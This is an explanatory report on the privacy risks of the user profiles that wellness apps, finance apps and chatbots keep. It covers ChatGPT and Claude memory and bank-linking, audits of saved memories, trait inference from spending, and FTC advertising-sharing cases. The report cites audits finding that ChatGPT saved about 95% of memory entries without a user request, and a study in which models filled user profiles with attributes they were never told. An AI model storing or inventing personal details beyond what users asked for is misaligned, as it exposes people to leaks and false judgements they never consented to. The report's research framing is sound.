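# Privacy and safety risks of long-term behavioural models of users in wellness and finance apps

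## What does an app store when it keeps a behavioural model of a user?

Wellness apps ask people about their moods, sleep and habits, and finance apps collect data on their income and spending. Both have always kept a history, because mood charts and monthly budgets require one, but some now also infer from it what a person is like and what they tend to do next. General chatbots do similar work. OpenAI announced in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) that the chatbot could now read users' bank accounts, and said that more than 200 million people a month ask it money questions. Perplexity had begun linking personal bank accounts to its own chatbot one day earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account*.

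A record of this kind can help the user, and much of the appeal of these products depends on it. It can also reach people the user never meant to share it with, such as advertisers, thieves or an ex-husband's lawyer. Because it may show when the user's judgement is weakest, a company or a criminal could use it against them. How serious these risks are depends first on what the record contains.

In this report, a behavioural model is the lasting record an app keeps of one user, made up of the behaviour it has logged and the conclusions its software has drawn. The term does not refer to the AI system itself, such as the language model behind a chatbot, which has learned from huge quantities of text how to produce replies and is used by millions of people.

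### Four layers

The most basic data the app stores are raw records. The user types in some of them, such as a mood score or a journal entry, and a linked account supplies others, such as a card payment with its merchant, date and amount.

Computed features are values the software calculates from the raw records, such as how often and at what hour someone checks in, how long a streak of daily entries has lasted, and how this month's restaurant spending compares with that of the previous three months. They involve no judgement of the user's character, but they can be wrong. OpenAI warns in its help page *Finances in ChatGPT* that a spending total can be inaccurate if the software counts transfers, card repayments, reimbursements or duplicate pending payments as spending.

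An inferred trait is something the app concludes about a user that the user did not state, such as "impulsive when stressed". It may come from a fixed rule, a statistical model, or a language model that reads the user's journal. The same layer also includes trigger patterns and propensity models. A trigger pattern is a recorded link between a situation or mood and what the user tends to do next. A propensity model is a statistical model that predicts how likely a customer is to do something, such as return or spend more, usually as a plain score for each customer.

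The last layer consists of text memories, which are short notes in ordinary language that a language model reads in later conversations. They can contain material from any of the layers below, although they look the most harmless because they are only sentences.

Denise, a fictional user, is 41 and works on the front desk of a dental practice. For twelve weeks she enters a mood score from 1 to 5 in an app whenever she feels like it, often with a line of journal text. She has also linked her checking account to the app to track her spending. Her bank shares the time of each purchase with the app, which not every bank does.

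The user's mood log contains 30 check-ins after 11 p.m., 18 of them with a score of 1 or 2. One entry reads "Can't switch off, Mum's scan is Thursday." From the log alone, a reader would gather that she sleeps badly and has some hard nights. Her bank record lists late-night online purchases on 20 of the 84 nights, totalling $920, for clothes, kitchen things and a second yoga mat. Plenty of people shop at night, and an average of $46 a night is not alarming. The software then matches the two records night by night.

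| Kind of night | Nights | Nights with a late purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Late check-in, mood 1 or 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Late check-in, mood 3 to 5 | 12 | 4 |
| No late check-in | 54 | 4 |

Denise bought something on two-thirds of the nights when she logged a low mood, but on only eight of the other 66 nights, or about one in eight. The low-mood nights also account for $696 of the $920 she spent. The joined record of her moods and purchases therefore contains a trigger pattern that neither source contains alone, in which she logs a low mood after 11 p.m. and then shops online. Denise could use this pattern to lock her card on a bad evening, and a retailer could use it to time a discount.

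The pattern is weaker than it looks. Denise was presumably asleep on most of the 54 nights without a late check-in, so she could not have shopped then. A fairer comparison is with the 12 nights when she was up late in a reasonable mood. She bought something on four of those, compared with 12 of the 18 late nights when she felt low. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven. If the app stores "impulsive when low" as an inferred trait, the record no longer includes that uncertainty. The text memory, "Denise shops online when she feels low late at night," leaves out even more. A language model given that sentence a year later gets no indication that it rests on 18 nights in one difficult spring.

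### How a chatbot's memory gets written

A language model does not by itself remember anything between conversations. Persistent memory gives a chatbot this ability by storing text outside the model. When the user starts a new chat, the product can give the model some of that text along with the user's message, and the model uses both to reply. The model itself does not change. Everything personal is in the stored text, so it matters who decides what goes into it.

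What ChatGPT stores about a user has changed twice, according to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*. The first version, from April 2024, kept a list of "saved memories". ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, typically an instruction such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Information the user had not flagged was mostly not saved. Entries also went out of date, because the system did not update them after the trip was over.

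In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as its list of saved memories. It also introduced the first version of "dreaming", a background process that writes memories from a user's chat history without the user asking. For a year, dreaming ran alongside the saved list because OpenAI did not consider it good enough to use on its own.

Dreaming V3, the version of ChatGPT's memory that OpenAI launched in June 2026, combines material from many conversations and revises it as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the memory used to be a list of separate facts and is now a continuous prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI began with paying users in the United States and planned to extend the system to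 free users within weeks, after cutting the computing power needed to serve them to about a fifth.

Under the 2024 system, Denise's remark about her mother's scan would most likely have stayed in the chat where she typed it, unless she asked ChatGPT to remember it. Under the 2026 system, the background process can pick it up, because OpenAI built that process to include context that "occurs naturally in conversation". It is unclear whether the process would keep this particular remark. Denise can check the memory summary page, where she can also correct or dismiss details and tell ChatGPT which topics to raise. But OpenAI describes the page as showing highlights, and she has to think to look there.

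Anthropic's chatbot Claude used to condense a user's chats into one summary every 24 hours. It now saves notes by topic during the chat, both automatically and on request. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users can open, edit or delete each resulting file. Memory is on by default for individual users, but it excludes sensitive subjects, such as health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity, unless the user turns on a setting. A notice then appears each time Claude saves a note on one of these subjects.

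Anthropic's help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists a few things that Claude never saves, even if the user asks, including government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status.

That default would probably keep "Denise has been feeling low" out of her record. It is less clear whether it would exclude "Denise tends to shop online after 11 p.m.", which doesn't mention health but implies much the same thing to anyone who has seen the table above. A filter that works by subject has trouble with inferences because the sensitive part of a fact may be what it implies.

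### Bank accounts inside a chatbot

Until OpenAI introduced its finance feature in 2026, a chatbot had only the financial information that a user typed or uploaded. The feature opened on 15 May as a preview for US users on the Pro plan, which cost $200 a month according to The Next Web, and reached the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June. By late 2026 OpenAI had extended it to the Free and Go plans, still only in the United States.

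To link financial accounts to ChatGPT, the user opens a Finances page or types a short command in a chat. ChatGPT then sends the user to Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, where the user signs in and chooses from more than 12,000 institutions. The software copies and sorts the data for a few minutes, then shows a dashboard.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. It can't move money, pay bills, trade or change account settings. The dashboard consists almost entirely of computed features: spending by category, this month compared with recent trends, subscriptions with their next charge dates, and net worth over time. Since launch, OpenAI has added an optional link to Experian, a credit bureau. The link provides a credit score and a report of the user's accounts, credit limits, payment history and recent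 credit inquiries, updated monthly. A tax planning tool takes in pay stubs and other tax documents.

ChatGPT stores "financial memories", a separate kind of memory for money conversations, alongside the linked data. They hold details that a bank feed cannot show. OpenAI's examples include "My rent is split with my partner" and a note that the user still owes their parents for a loan, so the record can describe people who never opened an account. Financial memories can also change how ChatGPT interprets the linked data. If a spending category looks wrong, the user can ask ChatGPT to reclassify the payment and remember the correction.

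OpenAI says that ChatGPT can also use the linked data in a regular conversation when a question relates to it, but not in a temporary chat, which leaves no history. In its launch announcement, the company described combining a user's accounts with what they had shared about their "goals, lifestyle, and priorities". OpenAI describes no feature that pairs moods with purchases. But if Denise talked to ChatGPT about her bad nights and also linked her checking account, OpenAI would hold both kinds of data, and a question such as "why do I keep overspending?" could lead ChatGPT to combine them.

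Claude's version launched on 5 November 2026 as a US beta for Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers. Keverenge (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, reported that it too runs through Plaid, is read-only and carries no sponsored recommendations. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026), a user can link up to 16 banks, and Claude gets each account's last four digits, balance and credit limit, and up to 24 months of transactions. It reads somewhat less than ChatGPT does, and cannot see investment holdings, trades, interest rates or loan terms. Anthropic does not train its models on chats in the finance hub, while OpenAI applies the user's general ChatGPT training setting.

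The larger difference is in memory. Anthropic says that once Claude has used linked accounts in a chat, it is "designed not to save anything from that chat ..." and not to search that chat later. OpenAI built financial memories to do roughly the opposite. Anthropic's rule keeps the joined record from lasting, so if Denise worked out her shopping pattern with Claude one evening, the next conversation would start without it. But the rule covers only what leaves a finance chat. It is unclear from the help page whether older memories, including any sensitive ones Denise has allowed, can enter one. Within the chat, Claude can still connect whatever she gives it. And "designed not to" describes an intention, so outsiders would have to test whether Claude behaves that way.

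### Why companies keep the record

The reason companies give most often for remembering users is continuity, so that someone doesn't have to explain the same gluten allergy every week, to use one of Anthropic's examples. OpenAI grades its memory system on whether it carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays up to date, and reports clear gains with each generation. These tests mostly reward remembering. The closest they come to testing forgetting is an instruction such as "don't bring up Stan again", which OpenAI lists as a preference about replies, not a request to delete stored information about Stan.

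Stored data also lets an app tailor its help. In OpenAI's showcase example, a user wants to save a little more. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT offers generic advice about takeout and forgotten subscriptions. With them, it finds about $1,620 of dining and drinks between 1 February and 9 May, proposes a cap of $450 a month and estimates that this alone will save $150 to $250 a month. The plan is more personal, but a detailed record makes even a wrong answer sound right, and the plan's arithmetic is wrong. Spending $1,620 over those 14 weeks comes to about $500 a month, so a $450 cap would save around $50. The plan's shopping cap would save roughly $90 a month, but the estimate is again $150 to $250.

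OpenAI has published a benchmark in which finance professionals helped grade ChatGPT's answers. PPC Land (2026) reported scores from 59.4 out of 100 for an older, faster model to 82.5 for the strongest. The benchmark compares language models with each other, but it does not measure how much better the same model does with someone's bank history, which a user would want to know before linking an account.

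The third reason, which companies talk about less, is that a record keeps customers. The longer a chatbot has been collecting someone's preferences, the more they lose by leaving. The evidence for this motive is indirect, and the best of it comes from firms trying to win customers from competitors. Anthropic offers people switching to Claude a prompt to paste into their old chatbot so that it lists every memory it has stored, including name, location, job, family, interests, goals and recurring topics, in the user's own words where possible. Era, a finance company that sells a memory shared between several chatbots, advertises in *How to use Claude Personal Finance with any bank* that changing assistants "no longer means starting your financial life over". This is a sales pitch, but it would make no sense unless people expected to start over when they switched.

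### Contextual integrity

Denise agreed to give the app her moods and to link her bank account, but it is still reasonable for her to mind what the app derived by combining them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in a 2004 law review article and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), explains why. In her view, every social setting has norms about who may pass on what, about whom, to whom and on what terms. Privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared, rather than that it stays secret or under the person's control. A patient who tells her doctor about her drinking expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not her employer, even though she volunteered the information. Denise gave the app her mood scores so that she might feel better, and her card payments went through a bank so that shops would get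 their money. Neither flow breaks a norm. A score for how easily she spends when she is unhappy is new information that she never gave anyone, and sending it to a retailer serves neither purpose.

The account is harder to apply to settings too new to have norms, such as a chatbot that receives both a user's reports of bad nights and their bank statements. Nissenbaum advises starting from the older setting that a new technology most resembles, then asking whether the new flow of information serves that setting's purposes as well as the old one did. For the chatbot, the answer depends heavily on which older setting one picks. If it is treated as a diary, no information should leave it. If it is treated as a financial adviser, it may hold a great deal of information about a client, provided it uses that information for the client's benefit. The Next Web notes that a human adviser has a legal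 obligation of that kind and ChatGPT does not.

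## How much can such a model reveal, and how accurate is it?

Users type in much of the sensitive material in a behavioural model themselves. People tell chatbots about their symptoms, for example, and some of those remarks are stored in the chatbot's persistent memory. Software has to predict other details, such as a mood or a trait, from card payments or phone step counts. Researchers have checked both kinds of record and found the stored remarks much more reliable than the predictions.

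### What ChatGPT saved about 1,057 users

In February 2026, people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their full ChatGPT histories for research through Clickworker, a site for small paid tasks. Zaman and Hoque (2026) audited the donations at Rutgers University in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. They excluded users who had sent ten messages or fewer, which left 1,057 people and 179,057 conversations. Using only the user's messages, they had Llama 3.3, a Meta language model that they could run offline, classify each conversation under one of seven kinds of health information and score its privacy risk from 1 to 5.

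The language model found personal health data in 38,165 conversations, or 21.31%. The definition was broad enough to cover diet and exercise, and also a user's age or job if they gave it as background to a health question. The researchers also told the model to treat any symptom as the user's own unless the user said they were asking for someone else, so a parent who typed only "what brings down a fever?" might well count. Two-thirds of the 38,165 conversations got the low-risk score of 2. The 6,532 conversations that scored 4 or 5 (3.62% of all conversations) are more worrying, because users typically named a hospital or doctor, gave a patient number, or disclosed a stigmatised condition such as HIV or drug use.

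Only 766 of the users had saved memories. The same language model scored their 7,051 entries.

| | Conversations | Memory entries |
|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 179,057 | 7,051 |
| Filed under a health category | 21.31% | 41.11% |
| High or extreme risk (score 4 or 5) | 3.62% | 3.63% |
| Symptoms, as a share of the health items | 16.02% | 4.31% |
| Stigmatised conditions, as a share of the health items | 8.13% | 4.66% |

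The 41.11% figure is hard to trust. The language model gave 5,760 of the entries a risk score of 1, which the scoring rules reserve for text with no personal health data. Only 1,291 entries (18%) scored higher, so at least 1,608 entries have a health label and a score that contradicts it.

By Zaman and Hoque's test, users had asked ChatGPT to save 4.64% of the entries, and it had saved the other 95.36% without a request. They searched the user's message just before each entry for phrases such as "remember this" and "save to memory", with equivalents in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. To allow for typing errors, they also accepted phrases that were at least 80% similar, based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one phrase into another. They chose 80% after reading 200 messages, because with a lower threshold they would have counted questions such as "do you remember the news?"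 as commands, and with a higher one they would have missed obvious typos.

The search can miss requests, which makes the 95% figure too high. "From now on, answer me in Hindi" contains none of the trigger phrases, a user may have asked two messages earlier, and the list has nothing in Nigerian languages such as Hausa. But even if the search caught only one request in five, users would have asked for less than a quarter of what ChatGPT saved. The unrequested entries were not necessarily unwelcome, since these users had memory switched on and some were probably glad of them.

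Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, got almost the same result from a different population. They examined 2,050 memories from 80 users, most of them in Europe and the United States, and found no user request for 96% of the memories. The agreement suggests that the pattern holds across countries, but they also used a keyword search, so it doesn't show what such a search misses.

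OpenAI has described this older memory system as relying on strong cues. The audits fit that description in one respect, since ChatGPT saved something from only about 4% of the conversations that Zaman and Hoque examined. But users had asked it to save almost none of that information.

Zaman and Hoque's evidence does not support their most serious claim, that ChatGPT condenses passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses. One of their example entries records that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever", which describes symptoms and names no disease. To protect the donors, they had a language model replace identifying details with invented ones, and they do not print the original conversations, so readers cannot see what changed between a conversation and its entry. In the table, symptoms make up a smaller share of the health items in memory than in the conversations,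 and the high-risk share is the same in both. The examples do support a narrower worry about outdated entries. Because the older system did not update its entries, a note about a two-week cough would keep describing it in the present tense until someone changed it.

All of these health percentages depend on a language model's judgement. The two researchers reviewed 200 of its decisions and accepted 188, or 94%. But they could see the model's label and its written reason, which probably made them more likely to agree than if they had labelled the conversations themselves. They also drew the 200 cases from across the health categories, so the check is better at catching misfiled conversations than health conversations the model missed. Dash and colleagues ran a stricter check on a similar task. Two of them labelled 100 memories themselves, using the same legal definitions of personal data they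 had given OpenAI's GPT-4o. They agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. The health percentages could therefore be quite inaccurate, but the 95% figure does not depend on a language model.

The smaller audit gives a better idea of what the entries contain and whether they are true. Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of the memories, including one that records a user's fear of failure in career decisions. Nearly three-quarters of these entries recorded a wish, a preference or a goal, so most were less intrusive than the term "psychological information" suggests. They also found health information in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's stated policy at the time was not to save such information unless asked.

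GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated 77% of the notes as restating or paraphrasing something the user had typed and another 14% as logical inferences. It found weak or no support for the remaining 9%. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Files that users had uploaded may support some of that 9%, but the judge could not see them.

Both audits cover ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 a memory summary had replaced the list as the default, and that as far as they could tell the data export no longer included the entries. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat this kind of audit on the system most people now use.

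### What bank records predict

Bank records don't describe a customer's psychology, so a model has to predict it. Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire, in *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?* (2019), tested such predictions on 2,193 users of a British money management app. The users completed a short personality questionnaire and consented to having their answers matched to a year of their spending, about two million transactions in all. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, on nine-tenths of the people and tested it on the remaining tenth. They did this ten times, with a different tenth each time.

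The correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, averaged 0.15 for the Big Five, which are broad personality traits such as extraversion and neuroticism. It averaged 0.30 for materialism and self-control, which have more to do with money. Across all seven traits it averaged 0.19, compared with 0.11 for a prediction from age and gender alone.

To see what correlations like these mean in practice, suppose the app had to say whether each user has more or less self-control than the typical user. Random guessing would be right half the time. If the predicted and questionnaire scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 raises that to about 60%, and a correlation of 0.15 to about 55%. The questionnaire was crude, since it measured self-control with a single statement, "I am good at resisting temptation". Correcting for noisy questions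 raises the correlations somewhat, to 0.42 for materialism and 0.21 for the Big Five.

Tovanich, Centellegher and colleagues, in *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns* (2021), tried again with 1,306 bank customers and added information about how spending changes over time. Self-control and materialism were again the easiest traits to infer, but the researchers still called inferring an individual's traits "a challenging task". A method that classifies 60% of people correctly gives only weak evidence about any one of them, but an advertiser choosing which 500,000 of a million customers to approach could still profit from it.

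Gambling is much easier to see, because the record of a card payment to a bookmaker includes the bookmaker's name. *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes* (Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues, 2021) used anonymous records from Lloyds Banking Group, the largest retail bank in the UK. Of 102,195 randomly sampled customers, 43% made at least one electronic gambling payment in 2018. The median gambler spent £125 that year, and the top tenth each spent more than £1,800.

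If one of these customers' gambling rose by ten percentage points as a share of spending, the rate of payday loans in the following month was 51.5% higher and the rate of missed mortgage payments 97.5% higher, after adjustment for age, gender and income. In a second sample of 6.5 million customers, followed for about five years, the heaviest gamblers were also more likely to die. Among 44-year-old women, the death rate was 50 in 10,000 for those who did not gamble and 69 in 10,000 for those who gambled 30% of their spending.

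These differences between groups are large, but they are weak predictors for individuals. The 51.5% rise in payday loans is from 0.97% to 1.47%, so more than 98 in 100 customers who put a tenth of their money into gambling did not have a payday loan. Muggleton and colleagues also caution that they cannot establish causation. Gambling may lead to debt, but debt or illness may also lead people to gamble.

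Researchers now want to detect mood from bank data. Many work on bipolar disorder, because a manic period can bring impulsive spending. People with bipolar I, the more severe form, are 50% more likely than healthy people to have declared bankruptcy at some point, according to *Assessing Acceptance and Privacy Preferences of Third-party Financial Data Sharing* (2026). But the evidence that an app could spot a manic period is thin. *Money and mental health* (Adedeji, Balaskas et al., 2026) reviewed 43 studies linking money and mental health, and only one used bank transactions. *Financial technologies (FinTech) for mental health* (Rodrigues, Bharathi et al., 2026) describes it as a case study of a single person with bipolar disorder, whose spending spiked during manic periods. It doesn't show how often a spike would mean mania in someone else.

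Adedeji and colleagues ran their search in May 2024, so newer work may exist. One later project, MoodMoney's *FinHealth* at University College Dublin, applies machine learning to anonymised transactions. MoodMoney describes detecting mood shifts as its aim, not a finding.

The evidence is stronger for dementia and other conditions that slowly take away a person's ability to manage money. *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared 16,742 bank customers who had lost that ability with 50,226 similar customers who had not. The first group had been less active in several areas of daily life, and some of the signs appeared years before anyone formally stepped in. But one measured difference between the groups was only one online banking login a month, which is too small to identify a particular customer.

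### Phones, wearables and diaries

Depression often changes how people sleep, move and use their phones, so researchers have tried to detect it from sensor data. In one of the best results, described in *PocketPPD* (2026), a team detected postpartum depression from Fitbit heart-rate and activity data with an AUC of 0.85. AUC is the chance that the software scores someone with the condition higher than someone without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The team had personalised its models by training them on data from the same women it then tested them on.

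Models tend to be less accurate on people they weren't trained on. The main test of this is GLOBEM, a set of phone and Fitbit data from students at the University of Washington. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports that it covers 497 students in four yearly groups, from 2018 to 2021. GLOBEM's researchers trained 18 algorithms on some of the datasets and tested them on others. *PULSE* (2026) reports that many of the depression results were near chance. These students attended the same university and were almost all of similar age, so accurate prediction would be harder for a wellness app with customers of every age and occupation. However, the pandemic fell in the middle of the period and may have made the years unusually different from one another.

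Small student samples have also made the method look more accurate than it is. *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning* (2026) cites a study that detected depression from the locations of 79 students. *OAK-Mind* (2026) reports that predictions of depression from GPS data were substantially worse in a large and varied sample than in a smaller group of students.

Diaries are closer to what a wellness app collects. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (Ganesan, Varadarajan et al., 2026) used daily video diaries from 238 people in a health programme for those affected by the World Trade Center attacks. Participants also rated their post-traumatic stress symptoms from 1 to 5 each day, and a language model had to predict the rating from the words in the diary.

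In a test with 20 of these people, the researchers changed only how they split the diaries between training and testing. On later days from people the model had already seen, it was off by 0.46 points on average, compared with 0.60 for always guessing the average score. On people it had never seen, it was off by 0.76, which was worse than the 0.62 from guessing. Later versions trained on far more people did beat guessing on new people, but they were still less accurate on them than on people they had already seen.

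A single accuracy figure combines how well the software can tell who has worse symptoms in general with how well it can tell which days are worse for a given person. Ganesan and colleagues also measured these separately. On later days from familiar people, the correlation was 0.96 for differences between people but only 0.30 for changes within a person. A trigger pattern, such as Denise's low moods and late-night shopping, depends on changes within a person.

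An app that has followed someone for a year can make more accurate predictions about them than about a new customer, because it can compare them with their own past. But the user has to supply that history, including regular reports of how they feel. The same record contains the most sensitive information, much of which the user has told the app directly.

### Why most of the flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate detector wrongly flags many people when the condition it looks for is uncommon. The following example uses hypothetical numbers.

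An app has 1,000 users, and 5% of them, or 50 people, are at risk of a serious depressive episode. Its detector is right 80% of the time for people at risk and 80% of the time for everyone else. It correctly flags 40 of the 50 people at risk and misses ten. It also wrongly flags 20% of the other 950, which is 190 people. In total it flags 230 users, and only 40 of them, or 17%, are at risk:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 17%

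The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the risk is. The table varies the base rate for the same detector and 1,000 users.

| Users at risk | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged user is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 30% | 240 | 140 | 63% |

The last row might describe an app that people join because they already have depression. In the 5% case, a flag still more than triples the chance that a user is at risk. That may be enough reason to show someone a helpline number, but it is a poor reason to record that they are depressed or to lower their credit limit.

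The same gap appears in real gambling data. Adedeji and colleagues describe software that identified problem gamblers from a gambling site's records with more than 80% accuracy. On a stricter measure, which depends on how many of the flagged people are problem gamblers, it scored between 38% and 58%, varying with the researchers' definition of a problem gambler.

False flags can accumulate in a lasting record. If the app in the example ran its detector once a week and kept every flag, and errors were independent from week to week, 59% of the users who are not at risk would have a flag on file after four weeks. In practice, errors are likely to repeat for the same people. For example, a nurse on night shifts looks like a poor sleeper every week. Fewer people would then have a false flag, but the repeated flags would make it seem confirmed.

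### Exposure and error

The 40 people the detector flags correctly and the 190 it flags wrongly face different harms. For the 40, the inference is true, and the harm comes from who learns of it. An employer or a relative may find out something the user had told nobody, or only a chatbot. This can happen without any prediction. One memory entry in Zaman and Hoque's audit, with its details altered, records that a user is in treatment for opioid addiction, and a bank statement with regular payments to a casino is about as explicit. The more accurate such a record is, the more harm a leak does, because the person cannot credibly deny it.

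The 190 could be harmed if someone acts on the mistake. An insurer or lender could treat a healthy person as a risk, and the person may never learn why. They have little reason to look for the error, because they never entered any such information.

Language models add errors of this sort by filling gaps. For *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), researchers gave models three facts about an invented user and asked for personalised content. Nearly half of what the models then treated as known about the user was information they had never been told, although some of it may have been reasonable guesswork. In a pilot with repeated rounds, nine of 12 models kept adding inferred attributes at a steady pace, and the five that added fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of them. Two others replaced most of what they had stored, so the build-up depends on the model's design. The real ChatGPT memories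 that Dash and colleagues checked were much better grounded, but those were notes from long conversations, while the models in the experiment had only three facts.

Better software reduces the harm from false flags but increases the harm from recording true, sensitive facts about people. If the illustrative detector were right 95% of the time instead of 80%, it would wrongly flag about 48 people instead of 190, but it would also correctly identify about 48 of the 50 people at risk instead of 40.

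## Who besides the app receives the data?

An app's developer is rarely the only one who sees a user's data. Most apps contain trackers, which are code from other companies that sends them data about how people use the app. Some developers also upload customer lists to advertising platforms. An app with a chatbot may pass messages to the company that runs the language model, and people there may read some of them. Finance apps often use a data aggregator, such as Plaid, which fetches the user's records from the bank.

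Data sharing for advertising is the best documented, mainly because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has brought several cases against health companies and published detailed allegations.

### How an intake answer becomes an advertising audience

Suppose Denise, the fictional receptionist, tries an online therapy service, which asks whether she has had therapy before she can see a counsellor. She answers yes, then enters her email address to open an account. The service now holds a fact about her health and an email address that identifies her.

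That fact can leave through a pixel, a website tracker made of a few lines of code that an advertising platform supplies and the service puts on its pages. When Denise opens her account, the code sends the platform an "event", a short message that someone has registered, with any details the service chose to attach, such as her email address and the treatment she wants. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also offers the Conversions API, which can send events directly from the service's servers, so an ad blocker in Denise's browser cannot stop them.

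The company can also share the fact in a file. Someone in the marketing department exports the email addresses of everyone who answered yes and uploads them to Facebook. Before the upload, software usually hashes the addresses, which turns each one into a fixed-length string of characters that nobody can directly convert back. Facebook can still identify people on the list because the same address always produces the same string. It can hash its own account holders' addresses in the same way and look for matches. If Denise used the same address for both accounts, Facebook can tell that she is on the list.

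Facebook groups the matched accounts into a "custom audience", and the service can then pay to show those people its adverts. It can also ask for a "lookalike audience" of other Facebook users who resemble them, so Denise's answer helps to pick out strangers who might want therapy. Even if the file doesn't contain her answer, the employee can reveal it by naming the audience "previous therapy", which tells Facebook that every person it matched has had therapy.

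### BetterHelp and Cerebral

In its March 2023 announcement of a case against BetterHelp, an online counselling company, the FTC alleged that the company gave users' email addresses, IP addresses and information from its intake questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising firm Criteo. The questionnaire covered depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, and users also gave their name, email address and birth date. According to the FTC, BetterHelp had promised at several points during sign-up to use or disclose health data only for limited purposes, such as counselling.

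BetterHelp's data sharing affected more than 7 million people, according to Lesley Fair, writing for the FTC. In 2017, she wrote, BetterHelp uploaded the addresses of nearly 2 million current and former clients to Facebook to show them adverts asking them to refer friends. In another period, it disclosed to Facebook that 1.5 million people had been in therapy before, which it knew from their intake answers. According to the complaint text in Clym's *FTC Settles Charges For Use Of Sensitive Data For Advertising*, BetterHelp had signed up only a little over 2 million users since it began, so most of the 7 million were probably visitors who never became clients.

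The law firm Perkins Coie explains that BetterHelp used the data to advertise again to people who had left without signing up and to find others like them. CyberScoop reports that between 2018 and 2020 BetterHelp combined email addresses with therapy history to reach similar people on Facebook, which brought in tens of thousands of paying users and millions of dollars.

BetterHelp hashed the email addresses, but the FTC said this protected them only in case of a security breach and did not hide users' identities from Facebook, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2023). The FTC also said BetterHelp knew that Facebook could match the addresses to profiles, and alleged that the company had given one employee "carte blanche" to choose which health information to upload. When journalists reported in 2020 that BetterHelp was sharing personal data, the company falsely denied it, according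 to the FTC's complaint as reported by Fortune (2023).

The FTC's final order, announced later in 2023, required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds and banned it from sharing health data for advertising. The payment was just over a dollar for each person whose information the company allegedly shared. BetterHelp settled without admitting wrongdoing and said that its advertising methods were standard in the industry.

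Later cases suggest that the methods were common. In April 2024, Cerebral, another online mental health company, agreed to stop using health information for most advertising and to pay more than $7 million, part of it for refunds over its cancellation practices. The FTC alleged that Cerebral had used trackers to pass data about nearly 3.2 million people to companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok.

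### Hims & Hers

The most detailed allegations so far are against Hims & Hers, which sells prescription treatments online for conditions including erectile dysfunction, anxiety and depression. The FTC, Utah, and Los Angeles County's lawyers acting for California sued the company on 29 July 2026. In November the FTC added Arizona, Florida, Nebraska, Ohio and Wisconsin as plaintiffs. According to *Hims & Hers faces seven states* (Rijo, 2026), the amended complaint contains 16 claims, several about billing and cancellation.

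The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) describes an intake form in which new Hims customers answered 5 to 15 questions about treatment goals, created an account, and then answered 25 to 50 questions about medical history. Hims recorded a "Complete Registration" when someone opened an account and a "Purchase" when they submitted the form. If the allegations are right, Meta could learn what a person wanted treated before they had given Hims their medical history.

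The FTC (2026) alleges that Hims uploaded about 14 million customer email addresses to Meta between September 2020 and June 2023, and that Meta matched about 10 million of them to its users. There may be fewer people than addresses, since one customer could appear on several lists. Hims allegedly also built 90 lookalike audiences and sent Meta about 8 million registration and purchase events through Meta's pixel and Conversions API. These figures come from the FTC's August filing; the agency had blacked out most of them in the July version.

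Some audience names included the condition, such as "All Time Hims ED Purchasers", where ED stands for erectile dysfunction. Others used code words, such as "Apollo" for mental health. The FTC alleges that Hims told Meta what the words meant, and quotes internal messages in which Meta staff wrote "Apollo (MH)". Snap, the company behind Snapchat, allegedly received five lists containing more than a million addresses in total, with names such as "All_Time_Hers_Psych_Signups". The FTC also lists pixels from 13 other companies on the Hims website, but claims only that many of them sent health information.

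For most of this period, Hims assured customers on its homepage that only the medical providers managing their care had access to their sensitive information. Hims denies the allegations. It told Gizmodo that under its privacy policy customers "may choose how their data is used", and that it uses what patients tell their healthcare providers only for their care. Gizmodo noted that this was not a denial of sharing. The claim about what patients tell their providers could be true even if the FTC is right, because the disputed data came from registrations and form submissions, not from conversations with a doctor.

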